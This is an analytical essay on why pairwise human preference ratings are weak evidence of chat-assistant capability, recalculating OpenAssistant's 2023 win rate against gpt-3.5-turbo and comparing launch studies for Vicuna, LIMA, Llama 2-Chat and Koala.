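# Human preference ratings as the only evaluation of open chat assistants: what they show about capability

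## Pairwise preference ratings and the inference from preference to capability

A chat assistant is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. Commercial models are offered only as a paid or hosted service, and the companies keep them on their own machines. An assistant is open if its developers publish its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it, whether or not they also release their code and training data.

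Developers of open assistants have often claimed that their model matches a commercial one, often with only human preference ratings as evidence. They show people two answers to the same request, one from each model, and ask which is better. If the open model wins about half the time, they conclude that the two models are about equally good. For instance, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) reported in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that their open assistant won 48.3% of its comparisons with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, excluding ties. Such figures measure which answers raters prefer, but readers usually take them as a measure of capability, meaning what a model can do correctly when asked.

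### Cheap to build, hard to grade

Developers begin training a language model by feeding a neural network large amounts of Internet text and adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this text records people arguing, doing mathematics and recalling facts, so a network that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling the products of human thought. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, so someone who types in a question may get back more questions instead of an answer.

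Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The developers train the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, here conversations in which the replies look the way they want replies to look. The full recipe, as Kilcher and colleagues describe it, has two more stages. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. The developers then train the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. (So human preference can be the target of the training as well as the test at the end of it.)

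The base model is the expensive part, and by early 2023 a small team could download one. To make Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 demonstrations for less than $600. Futurism reported that they spent just under $500 of this on access to OpenAI's models, which generated the demonstrations. OpenAssistant's developers instead recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write and rate messages, then fine-tuned the freely licensed base model Pythia on these messages and ratings.

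Chat assistants are hard to grade because many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have many good answers and no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) identified this as the obstacle to evaluating the new open assistants that spring, since it is very hard to write a program that judges the quality of replies to open-ended requests. The paper proposed having people compare answers in pairs. This requires no answer key, and the raters don't have to agree on a scale. Two people might score the same toast seven and five out of ten, but each can still say which of two toasts they would rather give.

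### A blind comparison, step by step

The developers may write a fixed list of prompts or let raters type whatever they like. Both models then answer each prompt. For this step, the organisers choose which version of the opponent to query, what standing instructions to give it, and how long an answer to allow.

Next they remove the names, because a rater who knows that one answer came from a famous product may vote on reputation. They also randomize which answer appears on the left, in case raters favour a side. The rater reads both and picks one, or declares a tie. Some interfaces separate "tie" from "both are bad", which is useful because a pairwise comparison measures only relative quality, so two wrong answers can tie as easily as two right ones.

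The organisers then count. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and the usual practice is to leave ties out:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}$$

Another convention treats each tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose an open assistant wins 300 comparisons, loses 400 and ties 300. Excluding ties, its win rate is 300/700, or 42.9%. With half credit, it is 450/1,000, or 45%. Half credit moves the win rate towards 50%, and the shift is larger when ties make up more of the comparisons.

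*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three collections of public votes and found that 30–40% of the votes in each were ties. Rating systems normally treat a tie as a sign that the two models are equal. Tang and colleagues doubted this and had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes, by a relative 1–3%, even though those later votes included ties. A tie is therefore often evidence about the prompt. A study with many easy prompts will collect many ties, and counting each one as half a win for both models will make them look evenly matched.

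A win rate is also an average over prompts. For example, an open assistant might split the votes evenly with another model on everyday requests, which make up 90% of prompts, but win only 20% of the votes on programming requests, which make up the other 10%. Its overall win rate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%. Most readers would call that a near match, but it would mislead a programmer who relied on it.

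### From votes to scores

For two models a win rate is enough. With fifty models there are 1,225 possible pairs, too many to fill each with votes, so analysts fit a formula that gives each model one score and predicts every win rate from the differences. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. If model $i$ has score $x_i$ and model $j$ has score $x_j$, then

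$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}$$

If two models have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the analyst has to set the scale, for example by fixing one model's score. A score on its own therefore doesn't show how good a model is in absolute terms. If every model on a list improved by the same amount, the list would stay the same.

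The Elo scale, familiar from chess, is the same curve in different units:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point rating lead should win about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) ≈ 0.64. A 10-point lead gives 51.4%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. In chess, ratings change after each game in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results.

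Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. It implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. A single score also can't show that a model is strong at code and weak at verse. The basic formula doesn't allow for ties either. Ameli and colleagues tried two older extensions that do, both of which assume that ties become more likely as two scores get closer. When they fitted these extensions to ties in public votes, they found errors of more than 10%. That is consistent with what Tang and colleagues found about when people declare a tie. Analysts can also add terms to the formula for other factors, such as the length and formatting of the answers.

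The largest source of such votes is Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Any visitor can type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, after which the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe further precautions, such as filtering out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English. It first used Elo updates, then switched to fitting Bradley-Terry scores because these are better for statistical estimation. It rescales the scores to look like chess ratings,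 a change that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes as "purely cosmetic".

### Reliability, validity and capability

Researchers cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they infer them from its performance on particular tasks. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, scored in a way that does not depend on taste. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats any benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. MMLU, a widely used benchmark for knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In HumanEval, a coding benchmark, a model writes short Python functions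 and a computer runs them against tests.

Win rates and benchmark scores are both measurements, and neither is the same thing as capability. Social scientists ask two standard questions about a measurement, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) quote in *Measurement and Fairness* as "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" The first concerns reliability, whether measuring the same thing again would give about the same number. The second concerns validity, whether the number measures what people claim it measures. If someone's measured height differs by several inches from one day to the next, the method is unreliable. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men by more, but a man who falsely reports being six feet tall will probably give the same answer every time, so his answer is reliable but wrong.

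In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. More data reduces only random error. With 1,000 independent votes that are not ties, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of about three percentage points either way, and with 10,000 votes about one. Arena publishes such intervals for its scores, together with the best and worst rank each model could hold given all the models' intervals. These margins describe how far the scores might move if the same kind of people voted again on the same kind of prompts. If those people systematically prefer the more confident answer, more votes will measure that preference more precisely but won't remove its effect on the scores.

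Establishing validity requires other evidence, such as whether different measurements of the same thing agree, a check that psychologists use and Kearns applies to language models. Two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly, and should agree with each other more closely than either does with a geography quiz. By the same reasoning, if votes measure capability, models that do equally well in the votes should also do roughly equally well on tasks with right answers.

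### The inference and its premises

There are decent reasons to listen to raters. Chiang and colleagues complain that fixed benchmarks leave out the open-ended requests that people really make, that test questions leak into training data, and that for many complex tasks nobody can supply a definitive answer. Fresh prompts from live users avoid much of this. But the step from "raters prefer the two models equally" to "the two models are equally capable" needs several things to be true at once:

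1. The prompts represent the tasks that matter. This fails if raters mostly ask for things that both models do easily, while the people who will rely on the assistant need it for harder work.
2. The raters represent the users. This fails if the voters are mainly hobbyists and researchers, as Chiang and colleagues expected of their own site, and the eventual users want different things from an answer.
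3. The raters can detect errors. This fails if a wrong date or a bug in a program looks just as good as the correct version to someone who does not check it.
4. The raters reward correctness over presentation. This fails if people who could tell which answer is right still vote for the longer or better-formatted one.
5. The developers ran the opponent fairly. This fails if the commercial model had to answer in an outdated version, or under a length limit or instructions that its ordinary users never meet.

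The premise that raters detect errors deserves particular suspicion when the result is a draw. Suppose that only the commercial model is right on 30% of prompts, only the open assistant is right on 10%, and neither answer is better on the remaining 60%. Suppose also that raters vote for the correct answer when they notice a difference, and otherwise pick at random. Raters who catch every error will give the open assistant a win rate of 40%, which is the 10% plus half of the 60%. Raters who catch half the errors will give it 45%, and raters who catch none will give it 50%. Easy prompts also pull the win rate towards 50%, because they produce few errors to catch. Biases towards presentation, or a badly run opponent, can push it in either direction. A clear win for one model at least shows that raters could tell the two apart, even if it leaves open what they were responding to. An even split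 could come from two equally capable models or from raters who could not see the difference between unequal ones.

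## The OpenAssistant study of 2023, recalculated

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. The 48.3% win rate comes from a study its developers ran for their first release. They published their dataset and first models on 15 April 2023. That day one of the paper's co-authors, Stanley (2023), called the assistant built on Pythia-12B the most capable fully open-source one available. He cited no test for this, but said the team had trained it on more data than rivals such as Dolly, an assistant from the software company Databricks.

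The first version of the paper included the preference study, and the press reported on it. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that OpenAssistant's answers should approach those of gpt-3.5-turbo, "according to a comparative study with volunteers". The paper's appendix gave the votes for most of the prompts and the text of every answer, so anyone can redo the sums.

### What the volunteers compared

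Kilcher and colleagues compared OpenAssistant with gpt-3.5-turbo on 22 prompts, and the paper prints one answer from each model to each prompt. The prompts came from what they called their prompt lottery. So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts for the dataset that the project drew lots to decide which prompts to turn into full conversations. The test prompts therefore came from the same pool of writers as the training prompts, which may have given OpenAssistant a small advantage.

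The team recruited raters through social media and the Discord server where the project's contributors met. They received 348 submissions containing 7,042 comparisons. On average, each submission covered about 20 of the 22 prompts, and each prompt received about 320 comparisons.

Many of these raters already followed the project, and some of the answers revealed which model had written them. One prompt told the model to act as a regular human and introduce itself. OpenAssistant's reply begins "Hello, I am Open Assistant!" and the other begins "Hello, my name is ChatGPT." Several of gpt-3.5-turbo's refusals contain the phrase "As an AI language model". When Kilcher and colleagues cleaned their training data, they searched for a nearly identical phrase as a sign that a contributor had pasted text from ChatGPT. People who had worked on the dataset would have known what to look for. Arena has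 a filter for conversations that name a model because of this problem.

The 48.3% win rate excludes ties, which made up about a sixth of the votes, and has a 95% margin of error of 1.28 points either way. The paper also described OpenAssistant's answers as "93.5% as preferable" as those of gpt-3.5-turbo. That figure is the ratio of wins to losses, since 48.3 divided by 51.7 is about 0.93. Such a ratio can exceed 100%, and a model that won 60% of its comparisons would be 150% as preferable. The ratio measures how often raters chose each side, but not how much better they thought the chosen answer was or whether either answer was right.

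### Six prompts that gpt-3.5-turbo declined

The overall win rate averages very different results. OpenAssistant won as much as 95% of the votes on some prompts, but only 11% and 30% on the two coding prompts.

One of the coding prompts was to write a Python program that takes data from the user and displays it in a bar graph. The program from gpt-3.5-turbo asks for labels and values and then plots them. OpenAssistant's program has a comment that reads "Ask the user to enter some data", but the lines below it set the data to 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who ran the program would notice that it never asks for input. It also defines a second list of numbers that it never plots.

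OpenAssistant's highest win rates came on prompts that invited a refusal or a disclaimer. In six of the 22 printed pairs, gpt-3.5-turbo declined the request or gave a disclaimer. These prompts concerned a bomb, a street fight, a rating on a scale, a ritual for summoning spirits, using "ethical hacking" to obtain people's credit card numbers, and posing as a regular human. On the ritual, OpenAssistant mentioned offerings, chanting and candles, while gpt-3.5-turbo declined to give instructions for "any form of occult practices" and recommended qualified professionals. On the hacking prompt, OpenAssistant gave a numbered plan with some warnings, while gpt-3.5-turbo replied that this was illegal.

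This difference came partly from policy. Kilcher and colleagues had written guidelines for their volunteers that favoured useful feedback and warnings over refusing whole categories of request, and they found that the trained models followed these guidelines closely. OpenAI had made its model more cautious. A rater who wanted to read about summoning spirits had good reason to prefer the answer that described it. But that vote is not evidence of which model has more knowledge of rituals, because only one of them gave an answer.

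Without these six prompts, OpenAssistant's win rate falls from 48.3% to 34.2%. The appendix's table leaves out two of the remaining prompts, one about a king and one about the word "meme", and excluding them as well gives 33.7%. Subtracting the listed rows from the table's total shows that gpt-3.5-turbo won 312 votes on those two prompts and OpenAssistant 185, with 161 ties. By the paper's own conversion, a win rate of 34.2% means OpenAssistant's answers were about 52% as preferable as gpt-3.5-turbo's.

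The rule for dropping these six prompts depends only on the printed answers, so someone who had never seen the votes could apply it. This matters because all six helped OpenAssistant's average, and dropping them could look like picking prompts by their result. The "regular human" prompt raises a better objection. A chat assistant should be able to play a role, and gpt-3.5-turbo replied that it had no daily life, which one could fairly count as a failure to follow the instruction. Restoring that prompt would not change the result much, though, because the overall win rate would still be below 40% even if OpenAssistant had won 95% of the votes on it.

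Keeping all six prompts is also reasonable if the question is which assistant people would rather use, because refusals annoy real users. Refusals should then count in proportion to how often people make such requests, which were 27% of the prompts here. OpenAssistant won roughly 80% of the votes on those six prompts and 34% on the others. If one request in twenty drew a refusal, the same win rates on each group would give an overall win rate of about 36%.

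On the 16 other prompts, raters preferred gpt-3.5-turbo by nearly two to one, so they could clearly tell the models apart. It is harder to know whether they were responding to errors. Several of OpenAssistant's answers contain mistakes that a reader could easily miss:

- Asked where the word "barn" comes from, it traced the word to a Proto-Germanic "barn" meaning a wooden structure. The correct origin, which gpt-3.5-turbo gave, is an Old English compound meaning "barley house".
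- Asked why spaceships in science fiction have huge rockets when space has no friction, it explained that a ship's weight would gradually slow it down unless the engine kept pushing. A ship coasting in empty space keeps its speed.
- Asked about the history of "meme", it correctly credited Richard Dawkins, then added that the origin was unclear and offered a derivation from the African language Kikongo. Dawkins had explained the origin himself: he shortened a word based on the Greek for "imitated thing".

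All three answers are fluent and sound informed. The project's own model description warned that answers could look convincing yet contain completely fabricated statements, as Heise's *OpenAssistant* reported at the time. The votes record only which answer people chose, so they don't distinguish a rater who spotted the invented etymology from one who just found the other answer tidier.

### Thousands of votes on 22 prompts

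The margin of 1.28 points is what the usual formula gives for about 5,900 independent votes. It estimates how far the win rate might move if many more people like these raters judged the same pairs of answers. But readers of the claim wanted to know how the two models compare on the requests that people make in general, and the 22 prompts are a small sample of those requests.

Suppose a pollster wants to know the average height of people in a country and measures 20 people 300 times each. The 6,000 measurements would give the heights of those 20 people almost exactly, but the pollster would know little more about the country than after measuring each person once.

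The same reasoning applies to prompts. If $k$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number of votes on each, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true win rates across prompts, and $v$ the average variance of a single vote on a given prompt, then the standard error of the overall win rate is approximately

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{v}{k\,m}}$$

More votes per prompt shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more prompts.

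In this study the first term is much larger than the second. The 20 listed win rates average 48%, with a standard deviation of about 26.5 points. If the prompt is the unit of analysis, the standard error is 26.5/√20, or about 5.9 points, and the 95% margin is about 12.4 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a clear loss (36%) to a clear win (60%). Even if unlimited people had voted on the same 20 prompts, the margin would have fallen only to 12.3 points.

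The study is about as informative about requests in general as 70 votes, each on a different prompt. To reach a margin of 1.28 points with prompts this varied, the team would have needed around 1,650 prompts with hundreds of votes on each, or about 5,900 prompts with one vote on each. The second design needs no more votes than they already had. It would have been more work, because they would have had to generate answers to all 5,900 prompts, but a site where visitors type their own prompts comes close to this design automatically.

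Even the 12-point margin of error is too narrow, because it treats the prompts as a random sample of what people ask, when they were sampled from what OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote. The recalculated figure of 34% also has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 16 prompts. That is enough to show that the near tie depended on refusals, but not to establish the true gap between the two models.

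### Criticism and the public votes

Some of this was under discussion within weeks. Heise pointed out that OpenAssistant probably owed part of its result to censoring less than ChatGPT, and calculated that removing some positive outliers would lower its win rate to about 40%, which Heise still considered strong. The article also reported that Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher and founder of fast.ai, had criticised the claim that this was the first complete open-source chat model able to compete with gpt-3.5-turbo. One of the main developers told Heise that the evaluation covered only human preferences, and that no scientific evaluation of the model's capabilities was available yet.

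That last statement is accurate, and it claims less than people used the number to support. Read literally, the paper's phrase about preferable answers is also a claim about preference. But the same section describes the model as a strong competitor among large language models, which a reader would naturally take to include what the model can do.

Chatbot Arena, a larger test of preference, began collecting votes on 24 April, nine days after OpenAssistant's release. In the site's first table, Chiang and colleagues ranked an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia-12B third among nine assistants, all of them open. A week later, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added gpt-3.5-turbo in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). It scored 1155 and OpenAssistant scored 928. On the Elo scale, that 227-point gap predicts that OpenAssistant would win about 21% of comparisons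 with gpt-3.5-turbo. By 19 June the site had 42,000 votes, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put the scores at 1130 and 924, which predicts about 23%.

LMSYS did not specify which version of the OpenAssistant model it used, so it may have differed from the one in the study. The percentages are also predictions from ratings based on votes against many opponents, not direct counts. Still, they are well below both the original 48.3% and the lower end of its wider margin. They are closer to the 34% found when the refusals are excluded. That figure comes from only 16 prompts, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference, and the original study's more sympathetic raters may explain some of it too.

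The June table also included the knowledge benchmark MMLU, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored 70.0% and OpenAssistant 27.0%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would give about 25%.

The broader preference vote and the capability benchmark both showed a large gap between the two models. The near tie seems to have come mostly from this study's choice of prompts and raters. This supports using preference ratings when people collect them on varied prompts. It doesn't show that a broad vote will always reveal a gap, because the OpenAssistant model of early 2023 was weak enough that its failures were easy to see.

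### What replaced the study

Later that year the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without the preference study. In the abstract, Kilcher and colleagues replaced the win rate with the statement that models trained on their dataset "show consistent improvements on standard benchmarks over respective base models". Willison noted in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that Kilcher had already announced the project's closure on 24 October, and that the team considered the project a success because other developers were using the data.

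The new claim doesn't quite hold for the type of model in the original study. A later OpenAssistant model based on Pythia-12B averaged 60.28 on seven standard tests, mostly of common sense, reading and school science, while the base model averaged 60.33. The assistants based on Falcon and LLaMA, two stronger base models, scored about one or two points higher than their base models.

The paper gave no score for gpt-3.5-turbo on those seven tests, but it did on HumanEval, OpenAI Evals and Vicuna Elo. HumanEval is a coding benchmark, OpenAI Evals is a collection of varied tasks that OpenAI released with GPT-4, and Vicuna Elo rates each model based on pairwise comparisons.

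| Model | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-12B, later version | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon-40B, top-ranked conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-40B, mixed data | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned on examples | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B, also trained on preferences | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The later Pythia model solved 10% of the coding problems, against 72% for gpt-3.5-turbo. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked conversations solved 9%, yet it has the highest Elo in the table. Its 82-point lead over gpt-3.5-turbo corresponds to an expected win rate of about 62% between the two. According to the paper's appendix, language models made the comparisons behind that score, so this result is about model judges and doesn't show that humans preferred the weaker coder.

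Kilcher and colleagues noticed that the measures ranked the models differently. They suggested this might be because automatic evaluations are unsuitable for language models, or because different models and training data lead to different capabilities. They acknowledged that open models came close to ChatGPT on some measures but remained far behind on others. They also relayed anecdotal reports from users that OpenAssistant models sounded less robotic than commercial ones and did well at creative writing.

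The table gives little support to the first explanation, because the two task-based benchmarks hardly disagree. OpenAI Evals and HumanEval rank the six models in the same order except for the bottom two, whose HumanEval scores are 0.10 and 0.09. Their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Vicuna Elo's rank correlation is 0.03 with OpenAI Evals and −0.20 with HumanEval. Six models are far too few for a precise estimate, but most of the inconsistency among the three measures comes from Vicuna Elo, which is based on which answers a judge prefers.

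The second explanation is more plausible. A model could write pleasant, helpful prose and be very bad at Python, and someone who only wants help with birthday messages might be right to choose it. The Elo score might be the more useful number for that person, if the model judges' ratings match their taste. But it would then measure only one kind of performance, and the gaps in the other two columns would remain.

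Two pairs of rows allow a closer comparison, because each pair shares a base model. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked conversations has an Elo 139 points higher than the one trained on mixed data, but it scores lower on both task benchmarks, which may be because the mixed data included coding examples and school mathematics. For LLaMA, the developers trained the fine-tuned assistant further on human preferences. Its Elo rose by 89 points, its OpenAI Evals score stayed about the same, and its HumanEval score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. That fall is about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems and could be chance.

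## Other open assistants launched on comparisons with commercial models

In 2023, the developers of several open assistants, including OpenAssistant, claimed to have come close to a commercial model. That November, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the tasks on which developers said an open model had equalled or beaten ChatGPT. Vicuna, Koala, LIMA and Llama 2-Chat were among the best known of these models. Their launch studies differ a good deal in who judged the answers and how much the developers tested besides preference.

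### Vicuna and the 90% figure

LMSYS, which would open Chatbot Arena a few weeks later, released Vicuna-13B on 30 March 2023. The team had spent around $300 fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The launch post, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), had "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its title, and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

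GPT-4 judged the answers, and no people took part. It also wrote the 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay and coding. For each question, GPT-4 was shown Vicuna's answer next to one rival's and scored each out of ten, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores totalled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

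A ratio of total scores makes the losing model look close to the winner. Alpaca scored 583 to Vicuna's 704, or 83%, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with. Its answers to the same questions scored 638 alongside ChatGPT's and 704 alongside Alpaca's, a 66-point difference that is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

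LMSYS warned in its post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and could get facts wrong. It gave no capability benchmark results for Vicuna, arguing that existing benchmarks might no longer be enough. Other developers soon reused the 80 questions, and *QLoRA* (2023) reported that the assistant Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, again with GPT-4 as judge.

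### LIMA against GPT-4, Claude and Bard

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning an assistant needs. They fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, then compared the result with commercial models on 300 prompts, 70 taken from Reddit and 230 they wrote themselves.

Crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 58% with Google's Bard. Zhou and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4 as the rater and found largely the same pattern. The crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well, scoring 82% on a measure that gives half a point when only one of two raters declares a tie.

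The test prompts were not entirely new to the model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged "significant contact" between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts. When they checked 50 test prompts by hand, 43 resembled some training example in format. They judged 25 of LIMA's answers to these 50 prompts excellent and six failures. They also cautioned that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

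They reported no capability benchmark. But they did propose a theory, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that makes benchmarks relevant. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities as a base model, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. If that is right, LIMA was about as capable as LLaMA 65B. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, list scores for that base model and for GPT-4:

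- on MMLU, 63.4% against 86.4%
- on GSM8K, 50.9% against 92.0%
- on HumanEval, 23.7% against 67.0%

Raters found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, even though GPT-4 was probably far more capable. The prompts help explain this, since they included requests for parenting advice and a comedy routine about a power company, which are unlikely to reveal weak arithmetic. The hypothesis could be wrong, but then 1,000 examples of general advice and writing would have had to teach LIMA a great deal of mathematics and programming, which seems less likely.

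### Llama 2-Chat and its 4,000 prompts

Meta's study for Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, was much larger. Touvron and colleagues compared the 70B version with a March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo on 4,173 prompts, more than half of which were conversations with several turns. Three annotators used a seven-point scale to rate which answer in each pair was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, so its win rate excluding ties was 52.6%. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, Llama 2-Chat's win rate was over 60%.

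Touvron and colleagues concluded in the abstract that the models "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models". In the paper, they listed several limits of the human evaluation. Even 4,000 prompts don't cover what people do with these models, and theirs included no coding or reasoning tasks. However, one of the printed samples does ask about 35% of a jar of jelly beans. Annotators judged only the last reply in each conversation. Different prompts or instructions might also have given different results.

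Meta tested whether the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, affected its comparison of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. In the main study, ChatGPT ran with Llama 2-Chat's system prompt. When Meta removed that prompt from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. Meta had used the lower figure as its main result, but the eight-point change from this one decision was more than twice Llama 2-Chat's 3.5-point lead in the main study.

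Touvron and colleagues also looked into why Llama 2-Chat did better than ChatGPT on factual questions. They found cases where both models answered correctly and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. They warned that these votes don't measure how often either model makes things up.

The paper also reported benchmarks, but for the Llama 2 base model, which scored 68.9% on MMLU against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, 56.8% on GSM8K against 57.1%, and 29.9% on HumanEval against 48.1%. The near tie in the votes agrees with the benchmarks for knowledge and school mathematics. The large gap was in coding, which the human study left out. That gap may have been larger than these figures suggest, because the OpenAssistant paper later reported a HumanEval score of 72% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Fine-tuning can change a model's scores, so these numbers don't directly measure the assistant that people rated.

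Llama 2-Chat was less popular with users than one might have expected from its ratings. Lambert (2024), in *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, wrote that it "never was loved by the community" and that people had stopped mentioning it. He wasn't sure whether the cause was a backlash against its caution or a flaw in its training.

### The four designs side by side

These studies are hard to compare because they report their results in different forms, but the share of comparisons in which raters found the open model equal or better is available for all of them. For OpenAssistant, that share is about 57%, based on a win rate of 48.3% excluding ties and ties in about a sixth of the votes.

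| Open assistant | Prompts | Raters | Opponent | Equal or preferred | Benchmark reported at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 80, written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 45% | None |
| OpenAssistant, Pythia-12B | 22, from project volunteers | Volunteers | gpt-3.5-turbo | about 57% | None |
| LIMA 65B | 300, from the developers and Reddit | Crowd workers, then GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude, Bard | 43%, 46%, 58% | None |
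| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4,173, collected by Meta | Three annotators per prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.5% | Yes, for the base model |

This measure favours the open model because it counts every tie as a success for that model. LIMA tied with or beat Bard in 58% of comparisons, and Bard won the other 42%. If ties made up more than 16 of those 58 percentage points, Bard won more often than LIMA did.

The figures also vary in precision, and only the Llama 2-Chat comparison used enough prompts for a precise answer. If each prompt counts as one vote, the 95% margin from sampling prompts is about 11 points for Vicuna, six for LIMA and 1.4 for Llama 2-Chat.

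### From "no preference" to "can't tell the difference"

Koala, a 13B assistant from Berkeley, is an example of how such results changed in the retelling. A Google engineer described its launch study in an internal memo, which Patel and Ahmad published on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023), citing Bloomberg, named the engineer as Luke Sernau.

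The memo's timeline of open models has an entry for Koala, dated 3 April 2023, under the heading "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT". According to the entry, ChatGPT kept a slight edge when people compared the two, but more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. In the memo's main argument, Sernau calls the best small open models "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and asks who would pay for a restricted Google product when a free one of similar quality exists.

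The figure doesn't support the heading. If, for example, people preferred Koala in 25% of comparisons, ChatGPT in 45%, and neither in 30%, they would "prefer Koala or have no preference" in 55% of comparisons, even though ChatGPT would win 64% of those that weren't ties. People who preferred one answer presumably saw some difference between the two, and even those with no preference may be able to tell which model wrote which answer.

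Sernau summarised OpenAssistant's 48.3% result in a heading as "at ChatGPT Levels", but he gave the figure below it. He also called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect. Patel and Ahmad stated that they disagreed with the memo. The Decoder's *Open source language models are no match for GPT-4 and Co* reported that Berkeley researchers who later trained and tested similar models reached a different conclusion from Sernau's.

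The wording of Vicuna's 90% claim also changed as it was repeated. LMSYS's launch post began with 90% of ChatGPT's "quality" and a few paragraphs later called it 90% of its "capability". By August, *Text2KGBench* (2023) was citing "90% performance", though it explained that GPT-4 was the judge. In November, *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (2023) cited the figure without mentioning the judge, to support choosing Vicuna as the most capable open chatbot available for an experiment on reasoning. The launch post had warned that Vicuna was not good at reasoning.

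### How open-weight releases now support such claims

By 2024 Meta was using human ratings as one part of a larger evaluation. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared the 405B model with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a collection of about 7,000 prompts. This time the prompts covered coding and reasoning, roughly 60% were hard, and the teams building the model could not see them. Meta reported the ratings alongside standard benchmark results and found the two broadly consistent.

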